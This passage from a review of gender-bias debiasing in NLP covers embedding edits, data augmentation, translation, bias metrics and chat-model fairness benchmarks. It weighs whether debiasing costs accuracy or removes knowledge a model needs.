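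The WinoBias scores themselves show some loss of accuracy, though. On a separate set of test sentences, the three changes together raised the system's score from 47.7 to 60.3 on anti-stereotypical sentences that require world knowledge, but lowered it from 74.9 to 62.4 on stereotypical ones. On sentences that can be resolved by grammar, the score fell from 88.6 to 78.4 for stereotypical sentences and rose only from 77.3 to 78.0 for anti-stereotypical ones. The original system had apparently relied on stereotypes even where it could have used grammar, and it didn't get better at grammar when it stopped relying on them.

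### Frozen and trainable vectors

Lu and colleagues tested the same neural system, which keeps its word vectors frozen, and a second one, which starts from word2vec vectors and trains them further. To measure bias, they used sentences such as "The doctor ran because he is late" and compared how strongly each system linked "doctor" to "he" and to "she". They then averaged the size of the difference across occupations.

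| Treatment | Frozen vectors: F1 | Change in bias | Trainable vectors: F1 | Change in bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | | 69.1 | |
| Vectors debiased before training | 67.1 | −32% | 68.8 | −15% |
| Vectors debiased after training | | | 66.0 | −69% |
| Vectors debiased before and after | | | 66.5 | −53% |
| Gender-swapped text | 67.4 | −66% | 69.0 | −68% |
| Swapped text, debiased before | 67.1 | −83% | 68.5 | −75% |
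| Swapped text, debiased after | | | 66.1 | −31%, reversed |
| Swapped text, debiased before and after | | | 65.9 | −2%, reversed |

With frozen vectors, Lu and colleagues found that debiasing lowered F1 by 0.1 points and removed about a third of the bias, reducing the average difference in score from 3.00 to 2.03. Zhao and colleagues found a larger improvement in the same system, but they counted correct answers, while Lu and colleagues compared the scores behind the answers. If the other evidence in a sentence favors the right answer by 2.5 points, reducing the bias from 3.00 to 2.03 is enough to correct the answer, even though two thirds of the bias remains.

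When the word vectors were trainable, debiasing them before training removed only 15 percent of the bias. Debiasing them again after training brought the total reduction to 53 percent. Lu and colleagues conclude that the system had relearned the bias removed the first time, since otherwise the second round would have had nothing left to remove.

A single edit after training removed 69 percent of the bias but lowered F1 by 3.1 points. That is a serious loss for this task, although much milder than the damage the same kind of edit did to the language model. Using gender-swapped text removed almost as much bias and lowered F1 by only 0.1 points.

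Combining training on swapped text with debiasing the vectors afterwards made matters worse. The original system leaned towards "he" for nearly every occupation, but after both treatments it leaned towards "she" for every occupation. When the vectors had also been debiased before training, this new bias was almost as large as the old one. Lu and colleagues call this overcorrection. Training on swapped text may have adjusted the later layers to offset a male bias in the vectors. Removing that bias afterwards would leave the adjustment in place, tilting the system towards "she".

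### Classifying biographies

Unlike pronoun resolution, predicting a person's occupation from their biography doesn't require the information that "she" is female. In this task, hard debiasing increased the gender bias it was meant to reduce.

In *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) trained a recurrent network with frozen GloVe vectors on 397,340 online biographies, each labelled with one of 28 occupations. They measured fairness by the true positive rate gap, which is the difference between the percentages of women and men in an occupation whom the classifier correctly identifies. If it identified 70 percent of female surgeons and 80 percent of male surgeons, the gap for surgeons would be 10 points. They averaged the gaps over all occupations.

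They tested ordinary hard debiasing and a stronger version that removes the gender direction from every word, including "he" and "she". Equalised pairs differ only along the gender direction, so the stronger version gives both words the same vector. For comparison, they deleted gendered words from the text.

| Treatment | Accuracy | Average gap, points | Accuracy of predicting gender from the network's summary |
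|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 9.1 | 86% |
| Gendered words deleted | 80.4% | 7.0 | 68% |
| Hard debiasing | 80.7% | 11.9 | 88% |
| Strong debiasing | 81.7% | 6.9 | 66% |

Hard debiasing widened the gap by 31 percent and lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. The stronger version narrowed the gap by 24 percent and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. It was about as fair as deleting the gendered words and much more accurate, probably because the network could still use the information that "mother" and "father" mean a parent.

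Prost and colleagues think hard debiasing backfired because it made each person's gender easier to detect. They calculated the average gender component of all the words in a biography. It was −0.166 for men and −0.138 for women, but varied so much that the two groups overlapped heavily. About 95 percent of the words were neutral, and these added little to the difference (−0.159 against −0.148) but a lot of noise. On these figures, the remaining 5 percent, such as "she" and "husband", supply more than 60 percent of the difference. Hard debiasing removes the gender component only from the neutral words, so it removes their noise and leaves the signal from the gendered words.

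The last column of the table fits this explanation. Prost and colleagues trained a second classifier to predict gender from the network's summary of each biography, and its accuracy rose from 86 to 88 percent after hard debiasing. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because two points is a small rise beside a 31 percent increase in the gap, and the network can learn to focus on a single pronoun instead of relying on averages.

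They also tested the two steps of strong debiasing separately. Removing the gender direction from every word, without equalising, widened the gap to 10.3 points. Replacing both words in each pair with their average, without removing the direction, narrowed it to 8.0. Most of the benefit therefore came from making words like "he" and "she" interchangeable, which is similar to editing the text and very different from what the 2016 method aimed to do.

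The two tasks also differ in where the stereotype comes from. WinoBias mainly tests whether a system associates "she" with "nurse", and hard debiasing weakens that link in the vectors. The biography classifier can learn from its labelled examples that nurses tend to be women. To apply that stereotype, it needs only a clear sign of the person's gender, which the debiased vectors still provide.

### Fairer because everyone does worse

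A smaller gap doesn't always mean the disadvantaged group does better. *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models* (Zhu, Stureborg and Fain, 2023) tested four methods on the same kind of biographies and evaluated them separately for women and men. Only INLP edits representations. The "equality of opportunity" method adjusts a classifier's decisions to even out its true positive rates between groups.

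| Method | Accuracy | Gap across professions | Women recognised | Men recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.89% | 15.65 | 80.58% | 78.70% |
| INLP | 78.14% | 12.11 | 78.90% | 76.77% |
| Equality of opportunity | 72.81% | 11.98 | 73.35% | 71.41% |
| Word swapping | 79.79% | 14.15 | 80.56% | 78.51% |
| Separate classifiers for men and women | 79.87% | 15.61 | 80.57% | 78.67% |

(The gap is much larger than the difference between the last two columns because women do better in some professions and men in others. Zhu and colleagues squared the gaps before averaging, so these don't cancel out.)

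Every method lowered accuracy for both women and men. Word swapping and separate classifiers lowered it so little that "harm" overstates the effect. INLP narrowed the gap by 3.5 points and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points for women and 1.9 for men. The gap shrank in about 86 percent of professions, but women's recognition rate fell in about half of them. The largest losses, over seven points for each group, came from the method that does not change the representations, so the loss of accuracy isn't specific to edited vectors.

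Zhu and colleagues propose, as a first requirement, evidence that a debiasing method doesn't make the worse-off group even worse off. Their example is a hospital that advertises a surgeon's post to everyone a classifier identifies as a surgeon. If the classifier no longer recognises a woman as a surgeon after debiasing, she misses the advertisement, and it doesn't help her that more men miss it too. The requirement is less convincing when a classifier ranks applicants for a fixed number of interviews, because an equal loss of accuracy for both groups needn't reduce women's share of the interviews, and a narrower gap in accuracy may increase it.

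### Translation

Spanish has two words for "friend", "amigo" for a man and "amiga" for a woman, so an English-to-Spanish translator has to work out the friend's gender from context. Escudé Font and Costa-jussà (2019) tested this in *Equalizing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation with Word Embeddings Techniques* with sentences such as "I've known her for a long time, my friend works as an accounting clerk". They varied the occupation and replaced "her" with "him", "Mary" or "John".

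They trained transformers on 16.6 million sentence pairs. The models started from different word vectors and updated them during training. They measured quality by BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with a human one. The table shows the models that used the vectors for both English and Spanish.

| Starting vectors | BLEU | "Amiga" after "her" | "Amiga" after "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|
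| Learned from scratch | 29.78 | 99.8% | 69.5% |
| GloVe | 30.62 | 100.0% | 90.0% |
| Hard-debiased GloVe | 29.95 | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| GN-GloVe | 30.74 | 99.6% | 56.4% |

Escudé Font and Costa-jussà report a gain of up to one BLEU point, which is the difference between GN-GloVe (30.74) and vectors learned from scratch (29.78). Most of that gain comes from starting with pretrained vectors, since ordinary GloVe reached 30.62. GN-GloVe scored 0.12 points higher than ordinary GloVe, while hard-debiased GloVe scored 0.67 points lower. Hard debiasing lowered the score by 0.05 points when applied only to the English vectors and by 0.15 when applied only to the Spanish ones.

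The experiment is still evidence that debiasing doesn't always reduce accuracy, because a debiased embedding, GN-GloVe, gave the best translation score. But its 0.12-point advantage over GloVe in that one comparison could easily be chance, and it did worse than GloVe in the other two placements.

The gender results are even less certain. The model got every "Mary" sentence right with hard-debiased vectors in both languages, but none when only Spanish used them. With ordinary GloVe only in English, the model wrote "amiga" after "her" just 2.6 percent of the time. The test sentences are nearly identical, so a single tendency in the model can determine the result for almost all of them. Models that chose "amiga" also didn't always use the right form of the occupation. Several wrote that the female friend worked as a "mecánico", and only the one with GN-GloVe in both languages wrote "mecánica".

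*Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Adversarial Learning* (2022) claims an improvement only on some examples. It cites Saunders and Byrne, who reduced bias by further training on a small gender-balanced dataset and found that translation quality usually worsens as bias falls.

### Do bias scores for embeddings predict bias in applications?

Running WEAT on a set of vectors is much easier than building and testing an application, and many researchers have relied on WEAT. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, counted 34 conference papers from 2020 that used WEAT or its sentence version. They knew of no research confirming that a better score leads to a fairer application, so they tested whether it does.

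They made word2vec and fastText vectors more or less biased, either by removing sentences from the training text or by moving word vectors closer together or further apart after training. They then used the frozen vectors in systems for pronoun resolution and hate speech detection, and compared each system's bias with the WEAT score of its vectors. For hate speech, which they tested in English and Spanish, bias meant a difference in precision or recall between, for example, tweets attacking men and tweets attacking women.

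WEAT scores did not correlate consistently with bias in applications across the experiments. For pronoun resolution, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with bias when the vectors came from word2vec, but no significant correlation when they came from fastText. For English hate speech, WEAT's correlation with the gap in recall was positive when the vectors were edited and negative when the text was edited. The overall results for Spanish showed no positive correlation.

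Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues left out hard debiasing because it doesn't break up the clusters of biased words. They expected it to improve WEAT without changing an application's behaviour. But it did change a pronoun-resolution system's behaviour on WinoBias, which suggests that they were too pessimistic about that task.

Their word lists may also have hidden a real correlation between WEAT and bias in applications. One of their WEAT tests compares maths with arts, while WinoBias uses occupations such as physician and secretary. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (Katô and Miyao, 2024) repeated the experiment with 45 embeddings and took the words for WEAT from the application's bias test. The correlation between WEAT and bias on WinoBias was between 0.83 and 0.91 with these words, compared with −0.22 to 0.11 with the standard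 lists.

Matching the words did not help with hate speech, where the correlations for gender ranged from −0.14 to 0.33. Katô and Miyao suggest that WEAT and WinoBias both measure how closely an occupation is tied to a gendered word, whereas a hateful word doesn't by itself make a tweet hate speech. Even for WinoBias, a perfect WEAT score of zero left an F1 gap of about 10 points, so they advise against using WEAT as a substitute.

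The text used to calculate a bias score can matter as much as the choice of words. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that a score correlated strongly with a language model's bias in applications when calculated on one dataset, but not when calculated on another (r² = 0.025).

### When a model learns the task from new data

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) directly tested what happens when a model is debiased and then trained for a task, which a correlation can't show. They applied SentenceDebias to RoBERTa at the word level, at up to 50 times the usual strength, and then fine-tuned the model to classify biographies.

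Debiasing reduced RoBERTa's preference for certain pronouns with certain occupations, but it had almost no effect on the finished classifier's bias. At every strength of debiasing, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she". Across occupations, the classifier's biases with no debiasing and with the strongest debiasing correlated at 0.96.

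Even a model with no pre-training ended up with much the same biases (a correlation of 0.93), although its accuracy was 80.4 percent instead of 86.3. It can only have learned those biases from the biographies. In a regression, the share of an occupation's biographies that used "she" explained far more of the classifier's bias than RoBERTa's original associations did.

In a classifier that flags toxic comments, adding random noise to RoBERTa's embeddings reduced the typical bias a little, but not the largest biases, such as the one against comments containing the word "gay". One kind of noise also lowered accuracy from 94.3 to 80.4 percent.

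Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, ran similar experiments on BERT, using random noise and an untrained model, and got mostly the same results. They did reduce the biography classifier's bias by deleting from the fine-tuning text 75 words that were close to "he" or "she" in BERT's vectors. The biased embeddings helped them find words that reveal a person's gender.

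However, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) found that a reduction in bias could carry over to a new task. It fine-tuned a language model on one task with an objective that penalised bias, then replaced the model's final layer and fine-tuned it on another task with no further debiasing. Unlike SentenceDebias, this method adjusts the model's weights by training, so the change may be harder to undo.

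### Chat models

Users of a chat model usually give it a task in a prompt without training it further, so it has no new examples from which to relearn a stereotype. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) found that the model's existing biases carry over strongly to prompted tasks. They tested Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral models on WinoBias, measuring how much the pronoun affected which occupation a model chose. They measured this effect first from the probabilities a model gave to each possible continuation and then from its answers to multiple-choice questions, and the correlation between the two measures across occupations was at least 0.94.

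Both measurements used the same sentences and the same kind of score, which makes a high correlation much more likely. The study also didn't debias any vectors. Its result shows that a stereotype in a model's predictions will probably appear in its answers to similar questions, but not that editing the embeddings would remove it from either.

The models did far better than the systems of 2018 on sentences where grammar determines the answer. Llama 3 70B chose correctly in 99.0 percent of the stereotypical sentences and 97.0 percent of the anti-stereotypical ones. Bias was greater when grammar did not determine the answer. In those sentences, changing the pronoun shifted the smaller Llama 3 8B's choice of occupation by an average of 48.7 points, compared with 7.3 points when grammar did determine the answer.

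A model's associations can be a poor guide to its decisions about people. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, asked eight recent models to guess social status from Chilean surnames, and then to score fictional candidates for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave upper-class surnames a probability of high status 62 percentage points higher than common ones, but the surname had almost no effect on its decisions. Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and the surname's effect on decisions was 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

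Eight models are too few to rule out a relationship, and the study concerns surnames and class, not gender. Each candidate's profile also contained four pieces of relevant evidence, which made a stereotype less likely to change the decision. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2018. When they reversed the genders in ordinary text, which contains many other clues, the F1 score of their neural system fell only from 66.4 to 65.9, although the same system had done badly on WinoBias.

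## Does removing bias also remove knowledge a model needs?

Removing a stereotype from a language model's predictions makes the model slightly worse at predicting text that follows the stereotype. This loss is unavoidable but should be tiny, and it explains hardly any of the damage in the experiments where model quality fell most. A more serious risk is that debiasing also removes information about group differences that matter, such as the fact that the American military draft applies only to men.

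### The argument that bias is meaning

The best-known objection to debiasing comes from Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, in the 2016 draft that introduced WEAT. They define "bias" more broadly than most of the field does, as any prior information that shapes a learner's expectations, and they call a bias that does harm a "prejudice". By this definition, associating flowers with pleasantness and associating nurses with women are both biases. Nothing in the vectors marks the second as more suspect, so an algorithm can't identify the prejudices without help from people who know the society.

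Some of these associations are also accurate. Across 50 occupations, the strength of the association between an occupation's GloVe vector and female words had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in that occupation who were women. For 50 first names that both sexes use, such as Kelly and Tracy, the correlation with census figures was 0.84.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues conclude that bias is "identical to meaning". In *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a blog post for Princeton's technology-policy centre (CITP), Narayanan writes that debiasing therefore "necessarily harms meaning".

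The draft also gives practical reasons against debiasing. Ideas of prejudice change over time and differ between cultures, so any fixed edit will go out of date. For example, word embeddings associate mental illness with more stigma than physical illness, and it isn't obvious who should decide whether to correct that. The same association can also be harmful in one program and useful in another. Software that assesses job applicants shouldn't associate programmers with men, but a historian inferring from old job advertisements whether men or women did the work needs that association.

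Caliskan-Islam and colleagues describe an AI system as perception followed by action. Debiasing, which they call "fairness through blindness", changes the perception. This leaves the system with an incomplete picture of the world, and prejudice can still return through words that stand in for the missing information. They would rather keep the associations and control how the system acts on them, much as people can learn a rule against prejudice without losing their implicit biases.

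In the post's comments, the computer scientist Hal Daumé III objected that being male is not part of what "doctor" means, although the two are correlated. Bryson answered that a word's meaning is the set of expectations people have about its use, but conceded that it may be going "too far to say that all bias is meaning".

Under Bryson's definition, the slogan is close to true, but it is no longer an argument against debiasing. Weakening the link between "nurse" and "she" changes the meaning of "nurse" by definition, but that doesn't show whether the change leaves anyone worse off. The cultural historian Ben Schmidt doubts the definition itself. In *Language is biased. What should engineers do?* (2016), he points out that word embeddings are only a compressed table of which words occur together, and that similarity in such a table is not the same as meaning.

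The version published in *Science*, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017), omits the word "necessarily" from its title. The word had described how bias gets into language, not what debiasing does, so removing it didn't retract the argument against editing vectors.

### When a loss of accuracy is unavoidable

For a language model, "necessarily" has a precise answer. Let X be everything the model can use to predict the next word before the edit, Z what it can use afterwards, and Y the next word itself. H(Y|X) is the lowest average loss that any model could achieve with X, and H(Y|Z) is the lowest with Z. The unavoidable rise in loss is

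H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X) = I(Y; X|Z)

The right-hand side is the information that X provides about the next word beyond what Z provides. It is never negative, and it is zero if the deleted part adds nothing to what remains. For example, after "Maria is a nurse, and", the name already makes "she" very likely, so the stereotype about nurses adds little to the prediction.

An example with assumed figures shows how large the rise could be. Suppose that when "he" or "she" follows a mention of a nurse, it is "she" 90 percent of the time, and that nothing else in the text reveals the person's gender. A model that knows these odds has an average loss on that choice of

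−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.33 nats

A model that guesses evenly has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so the edit raises the loss by 0.37 nats on each of these tokens. If they make up 0.5 percent of the text, a high estimate, the average loss rises by about 0.002 nats per token. That would raise perplexity from 83.4 to about 83.5.

When Lu and colleagues debiased their recurrent model after training, its loss rose by 2.60 nats per token. That is about 1,400 times as much, and no plausible change to the assumptions would explain the difference. Even if a person's gender were relevant to every word of the text, knowing which of two genders it was could lower the loss by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats per token, so most of the rise must have had another cause.

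The full rise in loss has two parts:

rise in loss = information deleted + change in how badly the model uses what is left

The second part covers cases where later layers can't use the edited vectors properly, which is the most likely explanation for Lu and colleagues' result. This part can also be negative, which would explain how Qian and colleagues penalised gender in the embeddings during training and got a slightly lower perplexity.

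Edits to an embedding table have a further peculiarity. Deleting one direction out of 300 almost never gives two words the same vector. The later layers can still tell "nurse" from "surgeon", and with more training they can learn all over again that "she" tends to follow "nurse". The edit has deleted no information in the sense of the formula, so it has no unavoidable cost. (Strong debiasing is an exception, because it gives "he" and "she" identical vectors.)

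But a model that can recover everything it needs to predict the text can also recover the stereotype. An edit can therefore leave language-model quality unchanged because it failed to remove the stereotype, as seems to have happened with Basta and Costa-jussà's debiased starting vectors. The model's loss has to rise only when the stereotype is really gone from its predictions, and then it rises by roughly the 0.002 nats in the example.

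### Can an edit to the embeddings alone avoid the cost?

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Does Debiasing Inevitably Degrade the Model Performance*, argue that it can. In their account, unbalanced training data distort both the embeddings and the later layers, and each distortion contributes to the bias in the output. They split the total effect accordingly:

total bias = [E(Y|x, k) − E(Y|x₀, k)] + [E(Y|x₀, k) − E(Y|x₀, k₀)]

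Here Y is the model's gender prediction for an occupation, x and k are the current embeddings and layers, and x₀ and k₀ are the correct ones. The first bracket is the embeddings' share of the bias, and the second is the layers' share. Liu and colleagues infer that a developer can correct the embeddings without changing the layers, and that this will not degrade the model.

The equation is true because it only subtracts a term and adds it back. But it describes pronoun probabilities and includes no measure of language quality, so it can't show that the correction doesn't reduce language quality. The theory also assumes that an unbiased model should give "he" and "she" a probability of one half each after any gender-neutral occupation. If real text has "she" after "nurse" 90 percent of the time, an even split predicts that text less accurately, whichever part of the model a developer adjusts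 to produce it.

The paper's debiasing method, DAMP, uses GPT-2 to generate 500 short openings for each occupation, such as "The nurse said that". The openings contain no gendered words, and "he" and "she" are both reasonably likely to come next. DAMP then adjusts the occupation's vector in small steps until the two pronouns are about equally likely, with a penalty for moving the vector far from its starting point. The rest of the model stays fixed. Unlike hard debiasing, DAMP targets the model's predictions directly and doesn't need a gender direction. It also compensates for bias in the later layers, although the paper's theory was meant to separate that bias from bias in the embeddings.

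| GPT-2 version | Original perplexity | After DAMP | Rise in loss per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 25.17 | 26.28 | 0.043 |
| Medium | 18.46 | 36.92 | 0.693 |
| Large | 16.44 | 16.53 | 0.005 |
| XL | 14.79 | 14.96 | 0.012 |

For the two largest models, the loss in quality is close to what the nurse example suggests. The medium model's perplexity doubled, which weakens the claim that correcting embeddings is harmless. Lost knowledge about occupations can't explain the doubling, since few tokens relate to occupations. One possible cause is that GPT-2 splits rarer words into fragments. "Jeweler" and "entertainer" share their last fragment, and editing that fragment's embedding affects every other word that contains it.

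Liu and colleagues report that older methods did far worse, but those figures look wrong. For the small GPT-2 after iterative nullspace projection, Liu and colleagues report a perplexity of about 7 × 10¹⁶, while Meade and colleagues had found 42.5. Choosing at random among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a perplexity of only about 50,000.

The evidence that DAMP removed bias is also weak. On StereoSet items about gender and occupations, the small model's stereotype score fell from 55.8 to 49.0, and the XL model's fell from 55.1 to 51.0. The medium model's score went from 53.7 to 46.3, which is just as far from 50 in the other direction. The reported percentages fit a test of only 57 items, so each of these changes is a difference of at most four answers.

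### Who chooses the new associations?

An edit that does little harm to a model's quality still replaces one set of associations with another, and someone has to choose the new set. In a July 2016 blog post, Bryson took Bolukbasi and colleagues to be proposing that AI should inject "subliminal cultural change". Bryson granted that this could do good, since people absorb language and enough examples of better usage might change how they talk and even think. But deliberate changes to a language have usually come from academics, editors, publishers and bodies such as the Académie française. Bryson asked whether technology companies should now set the norms, and whether the law would regulate them.

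Bryson also worried that an AI system that doesn't use words as people do would be more alien and harder to understand. That might help when people ought to notice they are dealing with a machine, but it might be dangerous when the system has to communicate in an emergency.

These questions apply just as much to a developer who leaves the embeddings alone. Whoever picks the training text decides whose usage the model learns, and later training changes what the model has learned, as it did in Gadhia and colleagues' study of OLMo 3. Hard debiasing is fairly open by comparison, because its word lists are public and anyone can object to them. On the legal question, Caliskan later argued in Brookings' *Detecting and mitigating bias in natural language processing* that regulating algorithms and models can help reduce the harm.

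Bolukbasi and colleagues worry more about the effects of leaving bias in place. They imagine a search for a computer science PhD student at a university whose directory has 127 nearly identical student pages. If the embedding puts male names closer to computing terms, the search engine may rank John's page above Mary's when the pages differ only in the name. The association may reflect a real imbalance among programmers, but it doesn't help this search because both students are already in the computer science programme. Removing it would improve the ranking.

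Bolukbasi and colleagues accept that the biased vectors could capture useful statistics in some applications, and that developers might use the originals there. But given the risk of amplifying stereotypes, they recommend that everyone else "err on the side of neutrality". Some people say that society should be debiased rather than word embeddings. Bolukbasi and colleagues reply that debiased software may help reduce bias in society in a small way, and that machine learning should at least not make it worse.

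Schmidt largely agrees with them, arguing that engineers don't need a professional ethicist to see that a job-recommendation engine needs debiasing, and that telling them to consult ethicists before they change an embedding would be "tantamount to telling them to do nothing". This is a little unfair, since the 2016 draft also advises engineers to choose training text with as little prejudice as possible and offers WEAT as a way to find it. But Schmidt is right about the draft's main proposal, a long-term research programme with cognitive scientists and ethicists, which offered very little help to an engineer who had to ship a product that year.

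Schmidt also suggests that the two sides may not be far apart, because the Princeton argument could be that developers should debias vectors when they use them, not when they distribute them. That seems the most sensible version of the argument for static embeddings, because historians and recruiters can each have the vectors they need.

### The dilemma for developers

Deery and Bailey (2022), in *The Bias Dilemma*, distinguish two standards that the earlier dispute had conflated. A language model is descriptively accurate if it reflects how people actually use language, and normatively correct if it reflects how they ought to use it. They imagine a camera called the iBlur that blurs anything morally objectionable. It would blur a robber's face, so the police would have no picture of the robber. People want a camera to be descriptively accurate even when what it photographs is objectionable.

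The dilemma arises when a model's outputs are biased because the model is accurate. If developers leave it alone, they risk spreading the bias. If they correct it, they may withhold information that people need, including people who want to fight the bias. Women made up 5 percent of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies in 2018. A search engine that showed many more women in its pictures of CEOs might encourage some users, but it would also hide the disparity from anyone looking for evidence of it. (Deery and Bailey doubt that real search results are accurate enough for this to be a true case of the dilemma.)

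Which risk is worse depends on the application. A speech recogniser has to transcribe a sexist sentence word for word, but a chatbot should never give that sentence as its own answer to a question about marriage. Deery and Bailey therefore prefer to leave the underlying model as it is and correct a system's outputs, because at that stage developers know what the system is for.

An example from Deery and Bailey shows that reducing bias need not reduce accuracy. They used Google Translate to translate "Did you meet John's brother? He is a nurse" into Turkish, which has no gendered pronouns, and back. The second sentence came back as "She is a nurse". Deery and Bailey still count that "she" as descriptively accurate about common usage. But the first sentence had already made clear that the nurse was a man, and a system that relied less on the stereotype would probably have translated the pronoun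 correctly. The pronoun-resolution systems that Zhao and colleagues tested made similar mistakes on sentences where grammar alone determined the answer.

The dilemma is also milder for static embeddings than Deery and Bailey suggest, because editing a copy leaves the original intact. A sociologist can study stereotypes in the original while a company builds recruitment software on the edited copy. The dilemma is much harder to avoid with a general chat model, since the sociologist, the recruiter and the translator all use the same weights.

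### Is old text the right standard?

The calculation about nurses assumes that the test text is true. O'Reilly's *De-biasing language* raises the obvious objection that fairness concerns the future, while data can only be historical.

If usage changed so that "he" and "she" were equally common after "nurse", a model that still gave "she" a probability of 90 percent would have an average loss of 1.20 nats on those tokens, compared with 0.69 for a model that guessed evenly. The even guess is the better prediction whenever the share of "she" is below about 73 percent. An edit that raises perplexity on old text could therefore lower it on newer text, or on text by different people.

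Deery and Bailey describe a dispute over whether a model should reflect its training text. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued in 2021 that text from the web overrepresents misogynists and white supremacists and underrepresents marginalised groups. If so, a model can fit its training text very well and still misrepresent how people in general use the language. Yoav Goldberg, a critic of hard debiasing, replied that reflecting the language of the training corpus is an equally valid aim. Goldberg's standard is easy to test, and perplexity measures it, but a low perplexity is weak evidence of how well a model reflects language use outside that corpus.

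Perplexity also doesn't measure knowing a fact separately from assuming it by default. If a language model gave "he" and "she" equal chances after "The nurse said that", its perplexity would rise slightly, but it could still answer correctly that most American nurses are women. The fact and the assumption are harder to separate in a static embedding, because the closeness of "nurse" to "she" represents both.

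### Recognising differences that matter

Asking a model directly about group differences is a better test of lost knowledge. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions to do this in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. In each set, the right answer depends on a difference between two groups for half the questions, and is to treat the groups alike for the other half.

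Four of the sets concern facts and law. In one question, a clothing shop bans its staff from wearing anything on their heads, and the model has to say which item the shop could forbid an interviewee to wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. The answer is the cap, because American employers have to make reasonable allowance for religious practice. The other four sets concern values, such as which of two insulting assumptions does more harm. Wang and colleagues expect some users to reject the values behind a set, and let them choose which sets to use.

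They score the answers in two ways. Difference awareness is the share of correct answers on questions where the difference matters. Contextual awareness checks that the model doesn't see differences everywhere:

contextual awareness = A / (A + F)

A is the number of correct answers on questions where the difference matters, and F is the number of times the model favoured one group when it should have treated both alike. Random guessing scores one third on both measures.

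Of the ten models Wang and colleagues tested, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o did best on older fairness tests, scoring at least 0.95 out of 1, but they rarely scored above 0.75 on the new questions. The older tests couldn't reveal this problem because 32 of the 37 fairness benchmarks the team reviewed reward a model for ignoring group differences.

Wang and colleagues then added four debiasing instructions from earlier research to the prompts of three larger models. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. It fell much more on questions about values, but the models also got facts wrong. After being told to be fair, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was. The exception was a set of questions about asylum, perhaps because the instructions made the models less inclined to deny asylum to both groups.

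The instructions didn't alter the models' weights, so the models still contained the facts they failed to use. This is a problem for Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, who wanted to leave a system's knowledge intact and control how it acts, because a crude instruction can produce false answers just as an edit to the model might.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suspect that models can recognise the relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment as a shortcut. They tested ten models on the four sets about values. As a remedy, they first ask the model whether group membership is relevant, then ask it the original question.

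In one set, the model must say whether an occupation should try to recruit more people from a particular group. The benchmark counts "yes, Black Americans" as correct for university and college teaching, a job in which Black Americans are underrepresented, and "neither group" for sewing-machine operation. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The last column follows from the overall accuracy Zhang and colleagues report.

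| Prompt | Correct where different treatment is right | Correct where equal treatment is right |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 76.8% | 44.0% |
| Request for an unbiased answer without stereotypes | 4.8% | 100.0% |
| Two questions in turn | 89.7% | 14.0% |
| Two questions, with the first answer supplied | 91.6% | 80.2% |

The request for an unbiased answer made the model choose "neither group" almost every time. Zhang and colleagues' own average for debiasing prompts is less extreme, at 24.8 percent, but it includes a prompt that only repeats the question. (The listed scores for that prompt contradict each other, probably because two labels were swapped.)

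Their remedy has the opposite fault. When GPT-5.6 Luna was first asked whether group membership was relevant, it answered yes in 96.7 percent of cases, and so it recommended special efforts for occupations that didn't need them. Its overall accuracy fell from 60.4 to 51.9 percent. The model did well on both halves of the set only when Zhang and colleagues supplied the correct first answer. The claim that the ability was there all along is therefore only half right for this model, which could act on the distinction but was poor at making it.

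Some evidence also comes from inside the networks. In seven smaller open models, Zhang and colleagues switched off the 100 neurons in each layer that responded most strongly when the first answer was that the difference mattered. Accuracy on those questions fell by 14.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when they switched off random neurons.

Neither group edited a model's vectors, so their results don't show how such an edit would affect difference awareness. The closest evidence comes from the larger Llama 2 model that Limisiewicz and colleagues tested, where LEACE also weakened the effect of factual gender, as in "king". Perplexity, the usual measure of quality, didn't change, so it didn't reflect this loss of knowledge.

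## Is it better to correct the training data?

Correcting the training data has usually removed more bias than editing a finished model's vectors, and has done less damage. In Lu and colleagues' recurrent language model, word swapping removed up to 85 percent of the occupation bias and barely changed perplexity. But correcting the data only helps a model that has yet to be trained, and automatic changes to text introduce errors. There is also evidence that leaving offensive text out of the training data can make a model harder to correct later.

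### How word swapping works

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) starts with a list of gendered word pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "actor" and "actress". Lu and colleagues' list has over 120 pairs. A program copies each training sentence that contains a listed word, replaces the word with its partner and adds the copy to the training data alongside the original. The copy keeps any label the original has. For example, "The doctor ran because he is late" becomes "The doctor ran because she is late", and the pronoun still refers to the doctor.

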